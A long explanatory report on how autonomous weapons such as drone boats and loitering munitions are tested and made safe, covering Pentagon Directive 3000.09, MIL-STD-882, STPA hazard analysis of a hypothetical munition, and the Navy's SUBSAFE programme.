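A simulator lets engineers run far more trials than they could at sea, without endangering anyone. After changing the software, they can replay an old accident exactly and see whether the boat now avoids it.

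Simulators can also make rare situations common. Suppose a drone boat meets a stalled vessel on one voyage in 10,000. Testers at sea could wait years for enough of these encounters, but in a simulator they can put a stalled vessel in every run. If the boat hits it in 3 per cent of runs, the rate of such collisions is 0.03 × 1/10,000, or three in a million voyages. No affordable series of sea trials could measure a rate that low.

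In that calculation, the figure of one voyage in 10,000 has to come from records of actual voyages, and the 3 per cent is reliable only if the simulator models waves, cameras and engines accurately. Three million clean runs in a poor simulator do not prove that the software is safe at sea. In the July collision, for example, the moving boat had just left the water, which a simulator with a flat sea would not have reproduced.

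A worse problem is that a simulator leaves out dangers nobody thought of. Probably nobody had simulated a GARC going into autonomous mode while being towed. Engineers can add that case now that it has happened.

### Software updates and new surroundings

A trial without failures is evidence only about the version of the software tested and the kind of place where it was tested. Strictly, testing should start again after every update, but nobody does this for every trivial change. Engineers can often show that an update affects only part of a program, so the test results for the rest still hold. This is harder with neural networks, because training one on new pictures can change how it classifies old ones.

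The Pentagon's rules have a sensible method for deciding what to retest. Engineers list a weapon's "operating states" and the ways it can move between them. Any new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. In the June accident, the GARC went from being towed to steering itself without anyone intending it, which shows why these transitions matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that retesting is also required when machine learning causes the change.

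The same rules require tests showing that people can reprogram an AI weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour. This is useful, but each correction is another software update. If 300 trials take a month and the software changes every two weeks, the version being tested will always be replaced before the trials end.

A new environment can weaken old test results just as much. Anduril acknowledges that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled with heavy Russian jamming early in the war in Ukraine, when many drones hit their targets only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. It redesigned Ghost extensively in response. Good results on an American range without jamming were evidently a poor guide to performance in Ukraine. The Navy wants swarms of drone boats partly to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, where it would also have to expect jamming. Tests off California are weak evidence of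 how the boats would perform there.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They are meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need realistic testing, including those exempt from senior approval. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it attacks only within the area and period its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

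The directive requires a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a large warhead should need more evidence than a small one. But it sets no number for "sufficient", so a programme manager could argue for 300 clean trials or for 30.

Most new autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior officials, both of which consider testing. Before formal development, the officials check that the design limits the risk to anything that isn't a target and that realistic tests are planned. Before fielding, they look at the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

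These reviews come too late to protect many testers. Formal development starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. So a company can have an armed prototype on a test range before either review. The GARC that capsized its towboat was unarmed, so the directive presumably did not cover it.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver under the directive within 30 days, including the reason and how long it will last.

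It is hard to know how much the reviews have achieved. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. The title of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests that, after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not say much about whether any weapon had gone through a review.

The directive's future is also uncertain, because the Pentagon missed the September deadline for the update that the White House ordered on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires the new version to fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 2023 text applies until a new one replaces it.

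Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the order. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked what would happen if the revision compressed testing. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces. Ordinary reliability tests would miss this danger. PureSource News quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as saying that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

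The pressure for speed has grown since then. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's separate drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed weapons. Hegseth has also issued guidance to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, the type of weapon that started the fire in Oregon (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Approvals can be sped up without reducing testing, since some of the delay is paperwork, but a fixed date can reduce testing, as a funding deadline did with the Osprey.

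### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing and for retesting after changes, approves test plans for major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards.

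In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. It also lost its contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant.

The office lost staff but kept its legal duties. Each remaining person has to cover roughly twice as much work, unless the office monitors fewer weapons or monitors them less closely. The services still run most of the tests, but fewer outsiders are there to notice when a test is too easy. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because they need checking again after each significant update.

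The drone boat accidents are poor evidence about the cuts. They happened around the time of the cuts or within the next two months, too soon for the cuts to have made much difference, and the office may not have overseen small experimental boats. Any harm from the cuts would also be hard to trace to them. If the office never asks for a test in heavy jamming and a drone later hits the wrong vehicle, investigators will probably blame the drone or its operator.

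### Testing with people nearby

In *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, Madeline Hart defends testing weapons until they fail, arguing that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. Hart, who wrote a book with the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, has an interest in the industry's reputation, but she's right about this. The towing accident revealed a dangerous fault while the boat carried no ammunition and rescuers were close by, and engineers then fixed the fault. More months of simulation might well have missed it, and somebody could later have sent the same message to an armed boat in a crowded harbour.

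The trouble is that future users get most of the benefit, while test crews take the risk with the least finished version of the machine. On 23 June the Replicator programme was less than two months from its deadline for delivering thousands of drones, a date the towboat captains had not chosen. (It delivered hundreds.)

Much of the risk to test crews can be avoided without testing less or predicting what the software will do. The captain on 23 June could have had a switch to cut the GARC's engine and a quick way to release the rope. Operators could keep other boats well away from a stalled one until they have stopped everything else that is moving. Testers can fly interceptors over bare ground or water instead of dry grass.

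Crews can also wait to add weapons until a boat has a good record without them, and the Navy has had about a year to build such a record. In June 2026 a Saronic drone boat rescued the crew of a helicopter that had gone down at sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The rescue was impressive, but by the same arithmetic a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The following month the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). An accidental command to an armed GARC could do far more harm than capsizing a towboat, so crews need to retest the new physical button whenever the software changes.

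## Finding and designing out hazards in an autonomous weapon

Engineers gave the GARC drone boats a button to block accidental commands only after one capsized its towboat. System safety is the engineering discipline that tries to find such hazards before anyone uses a system, and then removes or controls them. It covers the whole system, including the operators, and starts during design. Testing alone isn't enough, because nobody can run enough trials to rule out rare failures.

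American weapons programmes follow the safety standard MIL-STD-882. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, developed an alternative approach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to identify how accidents can happen even when no component fails. Engineers can use both on the same weapon.

### The American standard, step by step

The basic text is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as the most current. The amendment added civilian harm to what a programme must consider, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), a briefing by the Pentagon safety officials DeLuca and Vega.

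Engineers begin by listing hazards. They examine the hardware, the software, how people interact with the weapon, and where soldiers will use it, and they study accidents with similar systems. They record every hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see, which makes it harder to drop one unnoticed.

They then rate how bad the resulting accident could be. "Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A "marginal" accident makes someone miss at least a day of work or does at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less is "negligible". Severe environmental damage can also put an accident in the higher categories.

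Next they estimate how likely the accident is. Severity and probability together give a level of risk:

| Probability | Example numbers | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
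| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | None | None | None | None |

The numbers come from an appendix that is only guidance. A programme can count accidents per flight, per flying hour or over the life of one weapon, as long as it records which measure it uses.

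The levels are very broad. Suppose an army buys 10,000 loitering munitions, each of which flies once. If the chance of a fatal accident is just under 1 in 1,000 per flight, the army should expect nearly ten fatal accidents. If the chance is one in a million, there is only about a 1% chance of even one. Both chances count as "remote" and both risks as "serious". The highest severity level also starts at one death, so it covers both a munition that might kill one soldier and a shared flaw that might make the whole fleet attack the wrong people on the same day.

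### The order of preference

The standard ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. The examples here are for a munition that might explode while its crew is handling it:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material. For training flights, the army could buy a version with no explosive in it.
2. Change the design so that the accident is less likely or less severe, for instance with a less sensitive explosive.
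3. Add a safety device, such as a fuze that stays locked until the munition is far away.
4. Add a warning, such as a light that shows when the fuze has armed.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a rule against touching a fallen munition.

A hazard is rated "eliminated" only if it has been removed altogether, which training and warnings cannot do. When an accident could be catastrophic or critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. The Israeli guidelines on fallen Atalef drones were a measure of the fifth kind.

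Some of the best measurements of how much the order matters come from cars. Jessica Cicchino of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision-avoidance equipment in 2017. Cars with only a warning had 27 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50 per cent fewer. Automatic braking can work even when the driver doesn't react to the warning in time. A weapon might benefit less than a car, because an enemy may try to deceive its sensors.

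### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk usually remains, and a named official must formally accept it before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the service's acquisition chief decides whether to accept a high risk, the executive in charge of a group of programmes decides on a serious one, and the programme manager decides on a medium or low one. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to accept any high or serious risk.

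The requirement that an official accept the risk applies to tests as well as operational use, so one weapon may need several acceptances. It therefore starts earlier than the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, which can come after a prototype has reached the test range. If accidents later show that a risk is higher than the engineers thought, an official has to accept it again.

Naming an official to accept a risk makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked it. But the risks these officials accept fall mostly on other people. The user representative can speak for the launch crew, but nobody in the process represents bystanders, such as a farmer whose harvester the weapon might mistake for a tank.

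Engineers who have to apply the standard also criticise it. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) faults it for giving little detail on which measures each level of risk calls for, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

### Why autonomous software gets the strictest treatment

Engineers can estimate how often a gearbox pin will break by testing many pins until they fail. But software doesn't wear out. A programming error has no effect until a particular situation triggers it, and then it causes the same failure every time. The probability of failure therefore depends on how often that situation occurs, which engineers rarely know in advance.

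The Department of Defense leaves probability out of its first assessment of software. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The highest category, "autonomous", is for software that controls dangerous hardware when no person or other system could detect a mistake and intervene in time to prevent an accident. Lower categories include software that leaves time for an independent person or system to intervene, software that issues commands something else must complete, and software that only supplies information.

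The result is a criticality index. At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At level 4, they need only run specified safety tests. Software that can kill someone without any chance of intervention is always level 1. If engineers skip the required work, the missing evidence counts as a risk.

The logic is that a person who can intervene provides one more chance to catch a mistake, while software without that person has to be right by itself. A weapon whose operator has to complete each attack could qualify for level 2, with less analysis of its code, if it also has enough independent backups. But if automation bias leads that operator to approve everything, the army has reduced the analysis without gaining a real check.

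### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Engineers use older methods of hazard analysis mostly to look for things that could fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, they take each part in turn and ask what would happen if it broke. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers using either method might have identified the gearbox pins at Lohatlha as a hazard. The methods are less suited to accidents like the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot computer correctly applied criteria that were too broad.

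Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses each command using a "process model", its picture of the current situation. Accidents often happen because that picture is wrong, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013). On the USS Gettysburg, for example, the sailors believed the IFF system was working when it was not.

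*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply this to real systems. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them, then draw the control loops. They work out when each command would be unsafe, then look for reasons why someone or something might give it then. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) points out that those reasons can include confused operators, flawed assumptions and missing requirements as well as a broken sensor.

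There is some evidence that STPA finds more than fault trees or failure mode analysis. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students used these methods on three systems, including a car's anti-lock brakes. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it. The students were not professional safety engineers, and nobody could check whether the extra requirements would have prevented accidents.

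The US Army has tried STPA on "launched effects", its term for drones that aircraft release in flight. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) reports that the analysis revealed missing connections between systems and produced new test cases. The Army's list of stakeholders included non-combatants as well as commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff and soldiers on the ground.

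### A loitering munition worked through

A hypothetical propeller-driven munition carries a camera and a three-kilogram warhead. It can search for an hour, and its software attacks any tank it finds inside a square five kilometres on each side. An operator on the loop watches the video and can abort an attack.

The losses to prevent are:

- death or injury of friendly soldiers, including the launch crew;
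- death or injury of civilians, or destruction of their property;
- failure of the mission, because an enemy tank that survives can also kill people.

The main hazards are that the munition might dive at something other than an enemy tank, fly armed outside its area or after its permitted time, or lie on the ground with a live warhead.

The control structure has three levels. A commander sets the area, the time and the type of target. The operator loads those orders, launches the munition, watches the video and can send an abort command. The software steers the munition and determines when it attacks, using the camera and a satellite navigation receiver. Each level has its own process model. For example, the commander may believe the farmers have left the valley, the operator may believe the munition has received the latest map, and the software may have classified a warm, box-shaped object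 as a tank.

STPA asks about four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command to attack and the command to abort:

| How the command is unsafe | Attack | Abort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | A real tank fires on friendly soldiers while the munition circles. | Refugees enter the area and nobody stops the attack. |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The munition dives at a combine harvester. | The munition breaks off and comes down on a friendly outpost. |
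| Too early, too late or out of order | The dive begins after a ceasefire has taken effect. | The command arrives when the munition is too low to pull out. |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The dive continues after the tank has driven behind a school. | The abort lapses when the radio link returns, and the munition resumes its old search. |

Because mission failure counts as a loss, the table also includes an attack that doesn't happen.

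Analysts then look for causes. The software might attack the harvester because dust covered the lens, which is similar to a part breaking. It might also attack with nothing broken, because its training pictures contained no harvesters or because a false navigation signal had drawn the munition into farmland outside its area. Causes outside the munition need no broken part either. The commander could have used last month's report on where people were working, or the launch might have slipped from dawn, when the fields were empty, to mid-morning.

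Each unsafe command turns into a constraint that engineers or commanders have to enforce:

- The software must not start a dive unless two independent sources place the target inside the permitted area.
- It must check the target and the time throughout the dive, and break off if either is no longer valid.
- After an abort, the munition must fly to a place chosen before launch, and must not search again without a new order.
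- The operator must be able to see which orders the munition is actually following.
- If the launch is more than 30 minutes late, the orders expire and the commander has to check the area again.

The last constraint costs almost nothing and could save the farmer, yet no amount of testing the camera would have led to it.

For a larger system, the list can become too long to manage. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, notes that applying STPA to a helicopter operation or a self-driving car system can produce up to a few thousand requirements, and that engineers have had no good framework for ranking them. STPA also produces no probabilities. MIL-STD-882 can help with both problems, since its severity ratings show which constraints to deal with first, and its acceptance step makes an official accountable for those that nobody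 can fully enforce.

### The main controls and what each one prevents

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* covers drones and robots. Engineers from government, industry and universities developed it for use with MIL-STD-882. Four kinds of control are especially relevant to a munition that chooses its own targets.

**Limits on area and time** prevent attacks in places and at times that the commander never considered. They work even if the recognition software is useless, because a munition confined to an empty valley can't hit the town beyond it. But the area limit needs a margin. If the munition's position could be wrong by 100 metres, and the blast and steering errors add another 150, it should attack only targets at least 250 metres inside the boundary. In a square 5 kilometres on each side, that leaves a square of 4.5 kilometres on each side,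 or 81 per cent of the original area. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the position error grows to a kilometre, the margin becomes 1,150 metres and only 29 per cent of the area is left.

**Aborting** is meant to stop an attack that has become wrong or doubtful. The munition can break off when an operator tells it to, when it loses its radio link, or when the software's confidence in its classification drops. An operator has only seconds to act. A 600-metre dive at 60 metres per second lasts ten seconds. If the munition needs the last three to pull out and the radio link adds a one-second delay, the operator has six seconds to notice the problem, decide and press the button. Breaking off at low confidence needs no operator and helps when the software has a poor view of the target, but not when the software is confidently wrong. Neural networks sometimes make such confident errors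 about objects unlike anything in their training pictures.

**An independent monitor** is a small separate computer that can block an attack but never start one. It guards against errors in the main software, which is usually too complicated to check completely. The monitor might compare only the weapon's position, height and time with the commander's limits, so engineers could analyse every line of its code. For example, if the main software starts an attack outside those limits once in 100 flights, and the monitor independently misses one such attack in 50, a wrong attack gets through once in 5,000 flights. But if both use the same satellite signal, and the enemy fakes it on one flight in 500, wrong attacks get through at least ten times as often. The monitor therefore needs its own way to find the weapon's position, such as motion sensors.

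Fighter jets already have something similar. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, then gives control back. It has saved more than ten pilots. But the ground is much easier to recognise than a civilian. A monitor that checks only position and time won't stop the munition from attacking a harvester inside its permitted area.

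**Self-neutralisation** deals with munitions that never find a target or fail to explode. When the permitted time runs out, the munition can destroy itself somewhere safe or disarm its fuze. The 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate the rest so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail only once in 100 times.

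### When jamming removes the abort link

All of these controls somewhat reduce the weapon's military usefulness. An enemy crew can escape by driving out of the permitted area, and camouflage that lowers the software's confidence below the level required for an attack will protect a tank. Self-neutralisation conflicts least with military aims, because no army wants to walk over its own live munitions or have the enemy collect and reuse them.

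The abort link, which lets an operator call off an attack, causes the most difficulty. Armies want autonomous munitions largely because jamming cuts the radio link to piloted ones. If a munition breaks off whenever it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 per cent of flights. If the munitions always broke off, an army would have to launch two and a half times as many to make the same number of attacks as it would without jamming. If they carried on instead, the enemy's jamming would remove the operator's veto on those flights.

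A compromise is to let the munition continue for a few minutes, on the assumption that the area is still as the operator last saw it. How long that is reasonable depends on the area. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cross the five-kilometre square in five minutes, so the operator's last view of a valley with an open road is soon out of date, but a view of a fenced military airfield might stay accurate for much longer.

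The munition could also switch to a shorter list of targets when it loses the link. It might then attack only a radar of a type that civilians don't use, and ignore anything that merely looks like a tank. It would keep some military value under jamming and avoid many of the likely mistakes. Designers have to decide how the munition responds to a lost link in any case, because software with no instruction for it will still do something.

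Commanders may be tempted to switch safety protections off. If the only choices are a munition that aborts its attack as soon as it is jammed and one with no protection, soldiers under attack will probably choose the second. Limits that allow most legitimate attacks might therefore prevent more accidents in practice than stricter ones.

### What machine learning breaks

With ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement such as "do not attack outside the area" to particular lines of code and read them. A neural network that recognises tanks has no line of code for telling them from harvesters. The code that runs it may be short and correct, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers can learn very little from reading them about what the network will do over a wheat field. The code analysis that MIL-STD-882 requires at level 1 is therefore least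 useful for the neural network, even though that is the part of the weapon that most needs it.

The Pentagon has known about this since at least January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter to a draft revision from that month, which called the standard "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. The letter said software safety had always assumed that software was deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output.

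A neural network normally stops changing after training and can then be as deterministic as any other program. But a camera over a battlefield never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a slight change in the light or the angle can change the classification. A correct answer in a test is therefore only weak evidence that the network will classify a similar picture correctly.

Many of the causes Green lists lie in the training data. The pictures may be mislabelled, leave out unusual situations, or come from places unlike the battlefield. Hazard analysis can still help if engineers apply it to the data. For the munition, they could list everything in a farming region that is warm, box-shaped and about the size of a tank, and check that the training and test pictures include each item in different weather. This would reveal whether pictures of the harvester were missing, but it would not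 cover a machine that nobody had listed.

STPA is also hard to apply to learned software, because analysts can't write down a neural network's process model as they can an operator's. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes extending the control loops to the people and processes that collect the data and train the network. Software that changes while running is even harder to analyze. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) adapts the method to such systems, but the simplest constraint for a weapon is to forbid learning after launch.

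Good test scores are a poor substitute for finding and designing out hazards. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a benchmark measures the performance of one component and does not establish that the whole system is safe. They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of misplaced confidence. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An army could easily make the same mistake by relying on a tank recogniser's results from a drone that flies at 1,000 metres when moving it to one that flies at 200, where every vehicle looks different.

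Kroll and colleagues also object to the idea that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety. They are right about much of the munition. The old methods still apply to its area limits, fuze, abort command and launch procedure, because these don't depend on how the recognition software works. The remaining risk is that the munition hits the wrong object inside its area limits. The most dependable control for that risk, and one near the top of the standard's order of preference, is to use the munition only where nothing could be confused with a tank. This works much better in an empty desert than in a war over farmland, where the enemy's tanks and the harvesters are in the same fields.

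### The unfinished revision

The Pentagon has been slow to put any of this into its main standard, MIL-STD-882. A working group set up in 2021 could recommend revising the standard, replacing it with a civilian one or cancelling it. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the group's technical team had listed 62 gaps by October 2024, and the Air Force would write a new edition, 882F, only if the group recommended one and a senior council approved it.

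In the meantime, individual offices are writing their own rules. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command was updating its software safety regulation for AI in 2024, and Mutuel expected the review to cover AI systems only up to those whose decisions a person can override. Mutuel concluded that methods such as STPA "carve an avenue but not a complete solution".

Apparently no one has measured how many weapon accidents MIL-STD-882 or STPA has prevented, whereas crash figures exist for automatic brakes. Researchers would need to know how often similar weapons cause accidents with and without the analysis, and armies rarely publish either number. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal that could help by giving Pentagon staff and contractors a way to report cases in which an AI system caused unintended harm, could foreseeably have caused it, or operated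 outside its approved limits. These reports would include near misses, which are more common than fatal accidents, so engineers would have data for estimating probabilities instead of having to guess.

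## The US submarine safety programme and the limits of careful organisations

A hazard analysis protects people only if the shipyard carries out the checks it calls for. The US Navy has kept its submarines from sinking for decades with SUBSAFE, a programme that makes sure people do those checks. Several researchers have asked whether armed forces could manage automated weapons just as carefully.

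### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, one of the US Navy's most advanced submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people on board died. Nobody knows exactly why the submarine sank, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction.

Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, about 400 of the untested joints were probably substandard too. One or more joints apparently failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Spray short-circuited the electrics, the reactor shut down and the submarine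 lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

The fault that started the sequence was hardly a surprise, because the tests had already shown that about one joint in seven was bad. The sequence otherwise looks like one of Perrow's normal accidents, in which small faults combine in ways nobody planned.

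### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months it had created SUBSAFE. The programme is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if some gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts critical to SUBSAFE's purpose and apply its rules only inside it.

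Every critical part needs "objective quality evidence", such as a weld record or a pressure test, signed by the worker who did the job. Without this evidence, the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The records are kept as long as the submarine is in service, and anyone who later works on a certified system must document that they restored it properly.

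Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but only a separate technical authority can waive a safety requirement. A third office audits the work, and any of the three can stop a certification until someone resolves its objection. On Thresher, by contrast, the schedule had limited how many joints the shipyard tested.

Auditors check individual submarines and the organisations that build and repair them, including contractors and Navy headquarters. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

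Even so, standards slipped. In the mid-1980s, after audits had revealed discrepancies, a senior review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy found the problem because it checked for it, which is a good argument for auditing a programme that seems to be working.

The programme is also hard to copy. NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, according to its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), and the exchange was still going on when the space shuttle Columbia broke up the following February. In SUBSAFE, a waiver is supposed to be an exception. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, for a little over 4,000 critical components.

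### Sixteen submarines, then one

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, so the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence on Scorpion pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented.

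Some accounts omit the loss of Scorpion. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) quotes Sullivan's figures but leaves out the sentences about Scorpion, and calls such losses "unprecedented since the advent of SUBSAFE", which is true only of certified submarines.

Counting Scorpion makes little difference to the statistics. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, with about a 1 in 40,000 chance of losing no more than one, so the improvement was not luck. It is less certain how much of the improvement SUBSAFE caused, because the earlier period included two world wars and much cruder submarines.

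### High-reliability organisations

In 1984 three researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, as Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts. They looked at air traffic control, power networks and nuclear plants, and went to sea on two American aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that, of everything they studied, carrier flying came closest to "the edge of the envelope".

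The theory of high-reliability organisations attributes these good records to the way people work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features such as independent backup channels, constant training, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a danger respond to it. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

People often cite SUBSAFE as another example. Most of its work happens in a shipyard before the submarine sails, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew has to notice trouble and react to it. That makes SUBSAFE a better model for a weapon with nobody on board.

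Dulac and colleagues think the theory is based on easy cases. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers behind the theory observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could postpone a landing in bad weather without much consequence. In war the crew also has to launch aircraft quickly, and safety may no longer come first. This is plausible, but Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war.

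They also point out that the junior sailor can stop a landing but not order one. Likewise, a munition's independent monitor can block an attack but never start one.

A good safety culture can also fail very quickly. The submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001 partly because sailors had not questioned what their captain was doing. According to a patient safety newsletter (APSF, 2003), the crew had gone from high reliability to low within hours. SUBSAFE could not have prevented the collision, because it deals with flooding.

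### Sagan's reply

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons, which the armed forces have every reason to handle carefully. He had expected the theory to explain why there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But when he searched formerly classified archives for near misses, he found a "long series of close calls", and concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe.

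One reason is that the armed forces have conflicting goals. They must always be able to launch nuclear weapons at a moment's notice but must never launch them by accident, and measures that help with one goal tend to make the other harder. Another reason is that secrecy, political manoeuvring and even cover-ups limited what anyone learned from the close calls.

Luck may also explain much of a clean record. *Army of None* counts at least 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 that came close to nuclear use. If these are treated like weapon trials, 13 incidents without a nuclear explosion are still consistent with a chance of up to about 20 per cent that such an incident ends in one.

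Somebody caught the mistake each time, but that is a much better defence of the theory in 1979 than in 2007. In 1979, a training tape left in a warning computer looked like a Soviet attack until officers checked the early-warning radars. In 2007, a B-52 bomber flew between two American bases with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know about, and nobody noticed until the next day.

### How Aegis crews write their own rules

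Scharre agrees with Sagan that careful procedures can't eliminate accidents, but he thinks they can make accidents rare. His main example is the Navy's Aegis system. For *Army of None*, he visited the Aegis training centre in Virginia, which Captain Pete Galluch commanded.

The crew of an Aegis ship write many of the rules, called "doctrine", for its automatic behaviour. In manual mode, people carry out each attack. Two partly automatic modes do some of the preparation but leave the decision to fire to a person. In the fourth mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. A crew can combine the modes, for example by using Auto-Special against cruise missiles while requiring a person to approve any attack on an aircraft.

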